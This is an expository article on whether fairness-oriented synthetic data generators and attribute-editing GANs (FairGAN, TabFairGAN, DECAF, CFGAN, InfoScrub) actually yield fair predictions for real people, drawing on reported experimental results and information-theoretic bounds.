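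Xu and Zhang conclude that, of their test settings, only training on synthetic data and testing on real data is meaningful in practice. Their figures for the ordinary GAN also support this. Nobody had altered its output for fairness, yet the model trained on it looked somewhat fairer when tested on synthetic records than on real ones.

### The model meets people the generator has not altered

The general cause is that the model learns from altered records, but its user applies it to unaltered people. Let h(x) be 1 if the model accepts someone with features x and 0 if it does not. Its risk difference among real people is

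$$\sum_x h(x)\,\big[P(x \mid S=1) - P(x \mid S=0)\big],$$

where P is the real distribution. On synthetic records, the formula is the same except that the generator's distribution P_G replaces P. The generator controls P_G, and it influences h because the model learns from its output. It has no influence on P, which includes the real rates at which women and men have career gaps. Shuffling makes the bracket zero for the synthetic data, so every possible model looks fair there. It changes neither the rule h nor the real distribution P.

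For the same reason, the limit that the balanced error rate places on a model's risk difference holds only for FairGAN's generated features. That limit is 0.23, assuming no attacker does better than the linear one. On real records, where the balanced error rate is 0.154, some linear model has a risk difference of 0.69. To get the lower limit for real applicants, the user would have to alter each applicant's record in the same way before giving it to the model. The older repair by Feldman and colleagues could do this if the applicant's sex is known, because it maps each value in a record to a new value. A generator that starts from random numbers can't, because it produces new records and has no procedure for converting existing ones.

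The career-gap example shows that a model trained on generated features that are independent of sex can still fail to achieve parity on real people. This undermines Xu and Zhang's argument for FairGAN, in which they infer from this independence that the model can achieve parity. The company's records include only people hired without a gap and people rejected with one. Generating any other kind of record would not help an ideally trained FairGAN, because the first discriminator would easily classify it as artificial, and it would hide sex no better than the existing kinds. The output would contain the two kinds in similar proportions for both sexes. A model trained on it would learn to hire people without a gap, and so would select 80% of real men and 20% of real women.

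FairGAN's theorem therefore does not guarantee its success on the Adult data. Since its models became fairer on real people, training must have changed how the generated features relate to the generated label. It probably weakened the link between income and proxies for sex, such as marital status.

In the career-gap example, the equivalent change is to weaken the link between the career gap and hiring. If the career gap is the only feature, a model can select equal shares of real men and women only by accepting people with and without a gap at the same rate. Such a model agrees with the company's past decisions half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Real datasets contain other features, so a model can usually keep some of its accuracy.

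### Fair with respect to a distribution

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, turned this point into a definition. They call it distributional fairness, and it involves two distributions. P′ is the one that produces the training data, and P is the one on which people will use the model. Let f* be the best possible predictor of Y under P′. Then P′ is fair with respect to P if f* satisfies the chosen fairness criterion when it makes predictions on P. For demographic parity, this means

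$$P\big(f^*(X)=1 \mid S=1\big) = P\big(f^*(X)=1 \mid S=0\big),$$

with both probabilities taken over the people in P.

If P and P′ are the same, the definition covers only whether the data are fair with respect to themselves. Van Breugel and colleagues consider that case uninteresting, because anyone can make any dataset fair in this sense by randomising or deleting the protected attribute. The shuffled table passes this test but fails when P is the real population of applicants, because the best predictor under P′ is the rule "no gap, hire".

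The definition refers to the best predictor because a publisher cannot control what users do with a dataset. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that users may care only about performance. If the data satisfy the definition, a user who optimizes only for accuracy will still train a fair model, provided the model is flexible enough and there are enough records.

They also prove that, for demographic parity, it is enough for the features that help predict Y in the synthetic data to be independent of S in the real data. FairGAN instead aims for independence between the features and S within the synthetic data. The career gap violates the sufficient condition because it predicts hiring in the shuffled table and depends on sex among real applicants.

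Under this definition, a dataset is fair only for a particular use. Suppose a second company uses the model trained on the shuffled table, and 30% of its female applicants and 30% of its male applicants have career gaps. The rule "no gap, hire" then selects 70% of each group, so the data are fair for this company even though they are unfair for the first. Van Breugel and van der Schaar note that a publisher who wants to guarantee fair predictions needs to know where people will use the model, and often does not.

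The guarantee also covers only the best predictor. A user may fit a cruder model or drop some columns to save effort. A proxy that the best predictor ignores may then stand in for information the cruder model lacks, and the unfairness can return through that proxy.

### TabFairGAN across penalty strengths

TabFairGAN seems vulnerable to this failure because its penalty does not depend on the features. The generator can lower the penalty by changing which records it marks as female, much as shuffling does, while leaving the relation between features and label intact. The critic limits this by penalising unrealistic combinations, such as a female husband.

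Rajabi and Garibay varied the weight of the penalty from 0.05 to 0.7 on the Adult data and trained five generators at each setting. They reported that the gap in the generated labels shrank considerably while the accuracy of a decision tree fell only slightly. These results do not include the gap in the tree's own predictions for real people.

Eitan and colleagues reproduced some of the original results, trained a classifier on the synthetic data and evaluated it on real data at different penalty strengths. Over most of the range between accuracy and fairness, the classifier could have a large gap even though the synthetic data had a small one. This mismatch disappeared only at the two ends of that range.

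When the penalty is very weak, the generator can copy the bias, so the data and the classifier are both unfair. When it is very strong, the generator collapses and gives its records the most frequent outcome. A model trained on those records reaches parity by making the same prediction for everyone, so it is useless for telling people apart.

Something similar can happen without an obvious collapse. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) trained a model on TabFairGAN's output and tested it on real records, with sex as the protected attribute. The model's parity gap was 0.042, compared with 0.058 for a model trained on real data. But its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.501, compared with 0.677 for the model trained on real data. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the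 synthetic data repaired the unfairness.

The gap in the labels is a poor guide even for comparing methods. Rajabi and Garibay also tested the repair by Feldman and colleagues, which alters features and leaves the labels as they were:

| Dataset | Method | Gap in the labels | Gap in the tree's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | TabFairGAN | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| Bank marketing | Feldman and colleagues' repair | 0.122 | 0.050 |
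| COMPAS | TabFairGAN | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| COMPAS | Feldman and colleagues' repair | 0.119 | 0.205 |

In both datasets, TabFairGAN nearly eliminated the gap in the labels, while the repair left much or most of it. But the trees trained on the two versions were about equally unfair, with differences well within the variation between runs.

### Adjusting the labels by probability

Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023) replied in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* that the problem is avoidable. They distinguish "naively fair" data, which satisfy parity only within the dataset, from data that lead to fair predictions on real people. All three work for MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data company, and tested their method with the company's own generator.

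Their aim is strong statistical parity, which is stricter than ordinary demographic parity. Most classifiers produce a probability, and the user chooses a threshold above which to accept. Strong statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates at every threshold, because parity at one may vanish at another. Suppose the analyst in the career-gap example restores the real sex column and relabels 60 of the 80 rejected women as hired, so that both sexes have a hiring rate of 80%. All 100 applicants without a gap now have a positive label, and so do 60 of the 100 with one. A model without the sex column will give people with a gap a probability of 60%. At a threshold of 50%, it accepts everyone. At 70%, it accepts only people without a gap, which means 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

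The method leaves the generated features alone and changes only the labels of the disadvantaged group:

1. Generate synthetic records in the usual way, with no fairness constraint.
2. Train a classifier on them to estimate each record's probability of a positive label.
3. Compare the distributions of these probabilities for men and women at 100 evenly spaced quantiles, and fit a function that maps the women's values to the men's. A woman who ranks at the 90th percentile among women gets roughly the probability of a man at the 90th percentile among men.
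4. Assign each woman a new label using her adjusted probability.

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 mixes the adjusted and original probabilities, so the user can choose a partial correction without retraining the generator. Steps 2 to 4 do not require synthetic records, and the procedure resembles a more refined version of Kamiran and Calders' relabelling.

Krchova and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the results and tested them on the 20% of real records that the generator had never received. They repeated this with ten synthetic datasets and averaged the absolute risk difference between men and women over 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. These are the results for LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees:

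| Training data | Adult: average gap | Adult: AUROC | Dutch census: average gap | Dutch census: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.197 | 0.927 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.910 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.015 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

These gaps are much smaller than TabFairGAN's, and they come from real people's records. The average includes thresholds near 0 and 1, where nearly everyone passes or fails, so the gap at a threshold used in practice could be somewhat larger. A much larger gap is unlikely, though, because the standard deviations at full correction were 0.014 or less. The first half of the correction lowered AUROC by one point on each dataset, and the second half lowered it by about two more on Adult and nearly four more on the Dutch data.

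Krchova and colleagues report a maximum loss of five percentage points, but in their own results, a random forest's score on the Dutch data fell from 0.892 to 0.831, a loss of about six points.

They also state two conditions for success. The generator must preserve the real distribution, and the user's model must predict about as well as the one that adjusted the labels. The experiments hardly test the second condition, because all four models are ensembles of decision trees, and a linear model might well behave differently.

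A larger concern is that the models may have had access to the sex column. Krchova and colleagues say they removed two columns from Adult, a sampling weight and a numerical duplicate of education, but don't mention removing sex. The adjusted labels are more favourable to women than to men with the same features, so a model with the sex column can learn a separate standard for women. It would then reach parity through disparate treatment, which Xu and Zhang ruled out by withholding the column from their classifiers. The Adult data also identify husbands and wives, so a model could partly apply a separate standard even without the sex column. Even so, Krchova and colleagues' results are not directly comparable with FairGAN's, and someone who is not allowed to use sex in a decision should not rely on them.

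### What an audit has to measure

To predict how a model will treat people, an auditor has to test it the way its user will apply it. The auditor sets aside real records, including the real protected attribute, before anyone trains the generator. Models trained on the synthetic data then make predictions for the people in those records. The auditor compares acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates between groups, because closing one gap can widen another.

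To catch the failures above, the audit should also report accuracy or AUROC next to every fairness gap, with a constant prediction as a baseline. Otherwise, a collapsed generator will look like a success. The audit should include a model trained on the real data and one trained on unmodified synthetic data, to show how much the fairness method changed the results. It should also test several kinds of model, including simple ones, at more than one threshold, and cover several generated datasets, because one run may be much fairer than the next.

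Generating synthetic data repeatedly can take little time. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) describes a fair generator built from decision trees that can produce 10,000 records with ten features in one second on an ordinary processor. The paper evaluates both the quality of the data and the models trained on them, and reports a better balance of fairness and usefulness than deep generative models achieve.

The harder practical problem is getting the data for the test, which requires real records that include the protected attribute. People often turn to synthetic data because they cannot share such records, so a recipient who has only the synthetic data cannot run the test. The publisher can, but the result applies only to the population in the original data. A user with different applicants needs to repeat the test on records from some of them.

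*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding group fairness measures to any evaluation that trains on synthetic data and tests on real data. It also proposes two checks on the data themselves. One compares each group's share of the records in the synthetic and real data. The other compares the distribution of labels within each group and averages the differences.

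These checks can help explain a bad result, but they cannot replace the test on real people. In the shuffled hiring table, each sex makes up half the records, so the first check shows no difference. The second gives 0.3, because the women's hiring rate rises from 20% to 50% and the men's falls from 80% to 50%. A successful repair could also give 0.3. The number shows that the relation between the labels and sex changed, as intended, but not whether a model will be any fairer.

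Few developers of newer table generators seem to measure fairness. Zhang and colleagues examined the experiments behind seven representative methods that generate tables with language models. The experiments for six methods explicitly evaluated how useful the data were, and those for the seventh did so in part. Only two methods were tested for fairness, and both were designed for it. The other five, all general-purpose, had no fairness test on either synthetic or real records. The sample is small and contains no purely GAN-based method, and Zhang and colleagues caution against reading it as an estimate for the whole field.

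## Can a causal model remove only the unwanted dependencies?

DECAF, the generator by van Breugel and colleagues, removes only the dependencies on the protected attribute S that the user selects. It uses a causal graph, in which each column of the table is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The user picks the arrows that carry unwanted influence, and DECAF generates records as if those influences did not exist.

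### One small generator per column

The columns with arrows into a column X_i are its parents, written Pa(X_i). A structural equation gives the value of each column as a function of its parents and some random noise:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{Pa}(X_i), Z_i).$$

If the noise terms Z_i are independent of each other, the distribution of whole records splits into one factor per column:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(X_i \mid \text{Pa}(X_i)).$$

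DECAF learns each function f_i with its own small network. The graph has no loops, so the networks can run in causal order, starting with the columns that have no parents and continuing with the columns that depend on them. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the finished records from real ones. All the arrows stay in place during training, so the generator first learns the biased distribution.

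After training, DECAF cuts the arrow from sex to hiring by giving the hiring network a substitute value for sex. The record keeps its original sex entry, and the other networks still receive it. Because cutting needs no retraining, one trained generator can produce several datasets under different definitions of fairness.

The substitute can be a random draw from the column's overall distribution or one fixed value for everybody. Suppose half the applicants are women, and an employer hires 80% of the men and 40% of equally qualified women. With random draws, the hiring network treats half the records of each sex as men's, so both sexes get a hiring rate of 60%. With "man" as the fixed value, both get 80%. Either choice closes the gap, but with random draws the network rejects some men whom the employer would have hired. In the *Supplementary Material for DECAF* (2021), van Breugel and colleagues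 found that a fixed value gave better data when they knew which group had suffered the bias. Their main experiments used random draws.

### Which arrows have to go

A hypothetical hiring table has five columns: sex, career gap, engineering degree, test score and hired. Sex influences hiring directly. It also influences hiring through career gaps, which are more common among the women, and through engineering degrees, which are less common among them. Test scores influence hiring but do not depend on sex.

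Besides demographic parity, DECAF supports two other main definitions of fairness. Fairness through unawareness requires only that a model make no direct use of S. Conditional fairness requires equal selection rates among people who have the same values of explanatory features R, which the user has declared legitimate. If R is the degree, men and women with a degree must be selected at the same rate, and so must men and women without one.

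| Definition | Arrows into "hired" that DECAF cuts | Arrows that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Sex | Career gap, degree, test score |
| Conditional fairness, given degree | Sex, career gap | Degree, test score |
| Demographic parity | Sex, career gap, degree | Test score |

The general rule uses the label's Markov boundary, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given these columns, the rest don't help predict the label. For demographic parity, DECAF cuts the arrow between the label and every feature in the boundary that depends on S. For conditional fairness, it cuts the arrow if the feature depends on S even among people with the same R. Unawareness needs one extra cut whenever S and the label both influence a third column, such as starting salary, because a model could then use sex together with salary to predict the label.

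Conditioning on R can also create a dependence. If people with high test scores were more likely to get a degree, test scores would differ between men and women with degrees. The rule would then cut the arrow from test score too.

The rule refers to two graphs. The synthetic graph determines which features a user's model will use, and the real graph determines whether those features depend on S among the people the model is applied to. In the career-gap example from the previous section, cutting the arrow from sex to career gap would achieve no more than shuffling the sex column did. Only cutting the arrow from career gap to hiring makes the data fair with respect to real applicants.

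### DECAF on the census data

Van Breugel and colleagues took their graph for the Adult data from *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016). To obtain demographic parity, they cut the arrows into income from sex, marital status, relationship, occupation, working hours, type of employer and education. For conditional fairness, they cut only the arrows from sex, marital status and relationship. They then trained a small neural network on each synthetic dataset and tested it on held-out records. The third column below shows how much the network's predictions change when only the sex entry changes.

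| Training data | AUROC | Effect of switching sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DECAF, sex column deleted before training | 0.769 | 0 | 0.044 |

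The strictest setting eliminates the gap but lowers AUROC to 0.672, from 0.781 without cuts. The two milder settings predict about as well as FairGAN, and their gaps are roughly half the size of FairGAN's or smaller.

Under the strictest setting, generated income depends only on columns that sex does not influence in the graph. One of these is race, so a model can still learn the link between race and income. A user could get a similar model by training on only those few columns of the real data. Van Breugel and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their results do not show that reaching parity requires a generator.

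In DECAF's results for unawareness, cutting only the direct arrow from sex to income removed almost three quarters of the gap. This is surprising because Zhang, Wu and Wu estimated that the direct influence of sex on income in Adult was 0.025, while the influence through marital status was 0.175. They used the path-specific effect, which measures the influence that travels along chosen arrows. Given those estimates, cutting the direct arrow should leave most of the gap, just as deleting the sex column did for Kamiran and Calders' decision tree. In DECAF's results, deleting the column before training worked as well as cutting the arrow, which weakens the case for the more elaborate procedure.

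Two independent teams have since tested the method. *Replication Study of DECAF* started from the published code, which was incomplete, so the team had to rewrite or add large sections. They reproduced most of the results on the usefulness of the Adult data. Their fairness results generally agreed with the original, but the numbers were not comparable. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied DECAF's cuts to nine generators. On Adult, the unawareness cut reduced the average gap for causal GANs from 0.164 to 0.144, a change within the margin of error, and did not change the gap for causal diffusion models. Their graph and some of their protected attributes differed from DECAF's, but Zhang, Wu and Wu's estimates would also lead us to expect a small change. DECAF's original figure of 0.054 is probably specific to its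 set-up.

### A test with a known unbiased truth

In census data, nobody knows what incomes would have been without discrimination. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore also used a set of credit applications and added the bias themselves. They changed approvals to denials for one ethnic group with a chosen probability, trained generators on the altered records and compared the results with the original records. Here the bias is an error in the labels, so removing it should make predictions fairer and more accurate.

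| Training data | AUROC for the group denied credit | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.713 | 0.511 |
| FairGAN | 0.680 | 0.510 |
| ADS-GAN, ethnicity column deleted | 0.827 | 0.413 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.877 | 0.099 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.011 |

ADS-GAN is a generator with no fairness method. Deleting the ethnicity column left most of the gap in its data because proxies such as postcode can stand in for ethnicity. DECAF keeps the column during training, so the approval network can learn ethnicity's effect on denials directly. Cutting the link from ethnicity to approval after training removes that effect and leaves the effect of postcode unchanged.

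This is the best argument for DECAF over simpler methods, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters put the bias on the arrow that DECAF cuts, and the dataset had only 379 records. FairGAN's gap of 0.510 is also hard to reconcile with a variant of the same test, where van Breugel and colleagues describe FairGAN's fairness as similar to DECAF's. The replication team could not reproduce the credit results, although they had changed the set-up considerably.

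### The same cuts in other generators

Van Breugel and colleagues expected their cuts to work in other generators, and Golob and colleagues tested this on three families of generators in 2,520 runs. The marginals-based generators fit a model to counts for selected pairs of columns, and the fairness rule excludes forbidden pairs before fitting begins. The causal diffusion models, like DECAF, use one network per column, but each network learns to remove noise from data instead of competing with a discriminator.

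Golob and colleagues trained random forests on the synthetic data and tested them on real people. Each cell gives the parity gap, then AUROC, for Adult:

| Family | No cuts | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.210; 0.794 | 0.125; 0.737 | 0.103; 0.640 |
| Causal GANs | 0.164; 0.770 | 0.036; 0.612 | 0.018; 0.535 |
| Causal diffusion | 0.159; 0.805 | 0.039; 0.622 | 0.025; 0.493 |

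The cuts narrowed the gap in every model family, so their effect does not depend on using a GAN. Golob and colleagues conclude that causal diffusion produces the fairest data, but with the cuts for demographic parity, its AUROC on Adult is no better than chance. On COMPAS, its AUROC is 0.515 and a gap of 0.137 remains. Enforcing conditional fairness also lowered the AUROC of the causal GANs and diffusion models by far more than the 0.012 in DECAF's own experiment.

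Part of the loss in AUROC comes from the substitute values. A network trained on real records may receive a combination of parent values that was absent from those records, such as a wife's marital status with a substitute sex of "man", and has to extrapolate. Excluding a pair of variables before fitting avoids this. For each arrow cut under conditional fairness, the causal GANs and diffusion models lost about two and a half times as much AUROC as the marginals-based generators.

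DECAF reproduced the data poorly. Golob and colleagues measured the distance between real and synthetic distributions over pairs of columns, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. On Adult, DECAF scored 0.597 before any cuts, compared with 0.103 for causal diffusion and 0.047 for MST, a marginals-based generator.

Other recent causal generators have different goals. *Causal-Aware Tabular GANs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to reproduce the real causal structure faithfully, so it would also preserve the unfair causal links. *FairPFN* (2025) generates artificial datasets from random causal models, then sets the protected attribute's outgoing weights to zero to get a fair version of each. A prediction model trained on these pairs doesn't need a causal graph of the user's data, but it does depend on how closely the random models resemble the real situation.

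### CFGAN: training the effect away

*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed CFGAN two years before DECAF. Like DECAF, CFGAN has one small network per column, but it removes the unwanted influence during training. It uses two generators that share parameters and noise. One imitates the real data, and the other simulates an intervention that fixes S at one value for everyone, regardless of its causes. One discriminator compares the first generator's records with real ones. A second compares the simulated outcomes when everyone is a man with those when everyone is a woman, and the generators learn to make these outcomes indistinguishable.

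The designer can target different effects by changing which parts of the graph the intervention reaches. To remove only the influence through marital status, the designer gives the new value of S to the networks on that path and keeps the old value for all the others. CFGAN can also compare the two interventions within a subgroup, such as people of one race and country of origin, which gives a version of counterfactual fairness.

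On Adult, CFGAN reduced the total effect of sex on income from 0.194 to 0.010. FairGAN reduced it to 0.002, but its data were almost three times as far from the real distribution on a chi-squared measure. One reason is that FairGAN is trained to remove traces of sex from every feature, whereas this version of CFGAN only equalises the outcome. A support vector machine was 81.3% accurate when trained on CFGAN's data, 80.9% when trained on FairGAN's and 81.8% when trained on real data.

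These effects describe the generated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues report the accuracy of models trained on those data, but not the models' fairness. In the hiring example, CFGAN can close the gap by weakening either the arrow from sex to career gap or the one from career gap to hiring. Its objective doesn't distinguish between the two, although only the second helps real applicants. DECAF's rule about the real graph addresses this problem.

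### What if the graph is wrong?

DECAF's guarantee depends on the causal graph being correct. If the graph lacks the arrow from sex to career gaps, DECAF will treat career gaps as unrelated to sex and leave their influence on hiring in place.

Algorithms can generate a causal graph from data, but the graphs are often incomplete or differ between algorithms. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied three well-known algorithms to Adult and found that they frequently fail to produce a single definite graph. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, also ran three algorithms on Adult. Paths that matter for fairness appeared in some of the resulting graphs but were absent or had no clear direction in others.

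A missing arrow is a bigger problem for DECAF than an arrow of unknown direction. Its three main definitions of fairness depend on which columns are statistically independent, so graphs that imply the same independences give the same list of features to disconnect from the label, even if some of their arrows point in different directions. For demographic parity, the user can make the crucial check without a graph, by testing whether the features still connected to the label predict S in the real data. Methods that follow causal paths, including CFGAN, need the directions.

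Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF's sensitivity by randomly removing, adding and reversing arrows in the credit graph. Removing arrows made the data worse, while the other changes had little effect, and they report that debiasing remained consistent. However, they did not allow any added arrow to create a new indirect route from ethnicity to approval, and the bias they had injected was direct. The test therefore provides little evidence about how DECAF handles indirect bias that the analyst's graph has missed.

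Hidden common causes are harder to check. Suppose the place where applicants grew up is related to their ethnicity and affects their current postcode, but the file does not record it. Ethnicity and postcode will be correlated even though neither influences the other, and an analyst who draws only direct influences will miss the link. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) calls the absence of such causes the most common untestable assumption in causal fairness. It found that counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than standard ones even when hidden causes were strong, so an imperfect causal correction can still help. Van Breugel and colleagues simulated a hidden cause by deleting education level from the credit data, and DECAF still produced better data than FairGAN. But the bias was again direct, and cutting the direct arrow removes it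 whether or not the file includes education.

Even with a perfect graph, the observations may not determine a unique value for an effect, because two causal models can fit the same observations and imply different amounts of unfairness. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a critical barrier to using causal fairness in practice. CFGAN assumes that the problem does not arise.

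The guarantee also covers only the best predictor. In the hiring example under conditional fairness, a model without the degree column will use sex and career gap to predict who has a degree, and will give lower scores to women who have one.

Like other methods that change only the data, DECAF cannot ensure equality of opportunity. Its fairness definitions are also all-or-nothing. The 80% rule tolerates some difference between groups, but an employer cannot set DECAF to leave only that much difference.

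### Who decides which arrows are unfair?

Van Breugel and colleagues compare two graphs with the same shape. In one, education affects a person's résumé, and both affect their chances of getting a job. In the other, race affects a person's postcode, and both affect their chances of getting a loan. Most people would accept the first and call the second redlining, but an algorithm given only the numbers has no basis for treating them differently.

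Whether a dataset shows discrimination can depend on which attributes the analyst considers legitimate. Zhang, Wu and Wu count influence through an attribute as discrimination if nobody can objectively justify using that attribute in the decision. They put marital status in this category for Adult. The influence through it is 0.175, well above their threshold of 0.05, which they take from British sex discrimination law of 1975. If an analyst considered marital status legitimate, only the direct effect of 0.025 would count, and the same data and graph would show no discrimination by that threshold.

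Researchers disagree about less obvious attributes too. DECAF's conditional setting for Adult treats occupation as a legitimate influence on income, and so do two of the three settings that Golob and colleagues used. Their third allows only education and working hours. One argument for keeping occupation is that jobs pay differently, so an income model that ignores occupation will be inaccurate. But employers may have kept women out of the better-paid jobs, in which case keeping occupation preserves the effect of that discrimination. A table of occupations and incomes does not record why each person entered their job. Zanna and colleagues note that the same variable can be a legitimate intermediate step in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

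The law requires similar outside evidence. An employer who defends a degree requirement as a business necessity has to show that the job requires a degree, and a correlation between degrees and past hiring decisions cannot establish that.

Someone therefore has to make the choice and answer for it. D-BIAS, an interactive tool, displays the causal graph so that a person can weaken or delete arrows and compare the resulting data. In a user study, it did significantly better than an automated approach on trust and accountability. When a dataset is published, the publisher usually makes the choice. Golob and colleagues see an advantage in this, because later users cannot undo a cut made inside the generator. That includes users who disagree with the publisher about occupation. Zanna and colleagues propose that analysts publish a "Causal Card" stating the assumptions and omissions behind a fairness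 claim and whether the claim holds under other plausible graphs. They would also let analysts conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

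## When a GAN edits an attribute out, is it gone or only hard to see?

The generators described so far produce new records from random numbers. Other GANs edit a real person's photograph, for instance by removing a beard or making the person look older, while keeping the rest of the picture recognisable. Someone could use these GANs to hide a protected attribute before sharing a photo or adding it to a training set. But every edited image is made from a particular original, so traces of the original may remain, possibly too faint for a person to notice.

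### How the editors work

IcGAN, an early editor, adds an encoder to an already trained conditional GAN. The encoder converts a photo into the generator's inputs, including the condition, so a user can switch the condition from "blonde" to "not blonde" and generate the face again. StarGAN instead trains a generator to edit photos directly. An attribute classifier, which learns only from real photos, guides the generator by checking whether the edited face has the requested attributes. StarGAN also uses a cycle consistency loss, which penalises the generator if it cannot turn the edited face back into the original.

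Wang, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *InfoScrub*, designed an editor specifically for hiding attributes. It begins by inverting the attribute. An encoder splits the photo into a list of attributes and a description of everything else, the user flips an entry such as "male", and a decoder calculates what to add to the original pixels to get a face with the opposite attribute. A further network then blends the original photo x with the inverted one x̄:

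$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x},$$

where λ can differ from pixel to pixel. Training adjusts λ so that an attribute classifier gives the blend a probability close to 50%. For photos of men, the network learned to add light make-up.

A related kind of generator replaces the person's whole identity. It turns a photo into somebody else's face with the same expression, so a model can still learn to recognise emotions from it. During training, one classifier checks that the expression is preserved and another checks that the original person is no longer recognisable. Using deliberately subverted generators of this kind, researchers have shown that passing the standard checks does not prove that the original identity is gone.

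### What a failed attacker proves

All these designs judge success by what some classifier fails to detect. Information theory shows how little such a failure proves.

Let H(S) be the entropy of the protected attribute S, which measures how uncertain S is before anyone sees the record. For two equally common groups, it is 1 bit. An attacker looks at a record x and gives a probability q(s | x) to each possible value s of S. The attacker's cross-entropy loss L is the average over records of −log₂ q(s | x) for the true value s. With two groups, an attacker that always gives each group a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always gives the true group a probability of 100% has a loss of zero.

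The loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(S \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who makes the best possible use of the record. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is never negative. The information that the record holds about S is H(S) − H(S | X), so

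$$I(S;X) \;\ge\; H(S) - L.$$

This inequality holds for every attacker, but it gives only a lower bound on the information left. A successful attacker proves that at least a certain amount remains. When an attacker fails, its loss is close to H(S), so the right-hand side is about zero and we learn only that the remaining information is zero or more.

For example, suppose each record has two coin tosses as features, which match for women and differ for men. Neither toss alone reveals anything about sex. A logistic regression on the two features does best by predicting 50% for everyone, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound is zero. An attacker that compares the two tosses is always right on the same records, so the bound for that attacker is the full 1 bit.

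Accuracy figures can hide a similar difference. Suppose an attacker guesses S correctly 56% of the time in a dataset with two equal groups. If it attaches a probability of 56% to every guess, its loss is

$$-0.56\log_2 0.56 - 0.44\log_2 0.44 \approx 0.990 \text{ bits},$$

so the records hold at least 0.010 bits each on average. That sounds negligible. But an accuracy of 56% is also what we would get if 12% of the records gave S away completely and the other 88% revealed nothing, because guessing gets half of the 88% right. A better attacker would be certain about the giveaways and answer 50% for the rest. Its accuracy would still be 56%, but its loss would be 0.88 bits and the bound 0.12 bits, more than eleven times as much. About one person in eight would have no protection at all.

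The loss in these formulas is an average over the whole population. An attacker can reach a low loss on its training records by memorising them, so a fair test needs records it wasn't trained on. The same limits apply to the linear attacker used to test FairGAN's records.

### Editors that overfit one classifier

Wang and colleagues tested how well three editors invert attributes in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photos of faces. As a stand-in for an unknown attacker, they trained a separate classifier, a ResNet-18, that had no part in training the editors. It recognised the attributes in unedited photos almost perfectly. The table gives its accuracy in per cent after each editor had inverted the attribute, so zero means complete inversion:

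| Attribute | IcGAN | StarGAN | InfoScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 79.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Male | 55.6 | 39.3 | 3.7 |
| Heavy make-up | 67.4 | 69.8 | 14.5 |
| Wearing lipstick | 63.7 | 72.9 | 11.5 |
| Young | 66.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

After StarGAN edited the make-up, the new classifier still gave the original answer for 70% of the photos. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in that StarGAN and IcGAN had learned to get the desired output from the particular classifiers that guided them. A GAN can do that by changing only the region that most affects its classifier's output, such as the bridge of a pair of glasses.

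The obvious remedy for incomplete edits is to keep training the guiding classifier on edited images, so that it learns to spot them. When Wang and colleagues tried this without their other changes, edits became more complete for three attributes and less complete for seven. They blame the classifier's boundary, which lies in a region with few examples, between faces with the attribute and faces without it. A generator can stop just across the boundary, where the attribute is still visually ambiguous. InfoScrub therefore uses one classifier for edits that remove an attribute and another for edits that add it. This moves each boundary closer to the real photos that the edit should resemble, so the generator has to change the image more.

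However, a complete inversion hides nothing from someone who knows about it. InfoScrub reduced the ResNet's accuracy on "male" to 3.7%. If the editor inverts every photo, an attacker can reverse the ResNet's answers and be right 96.3% of the time. In a balanced dataset, those answers carry at least 0.77 of the attribute's 1 bit of information. The ideal accuracy for hiding an attribute is 50%, so StarGAN's 39.3% is better than InfoScrub's 3.7%.

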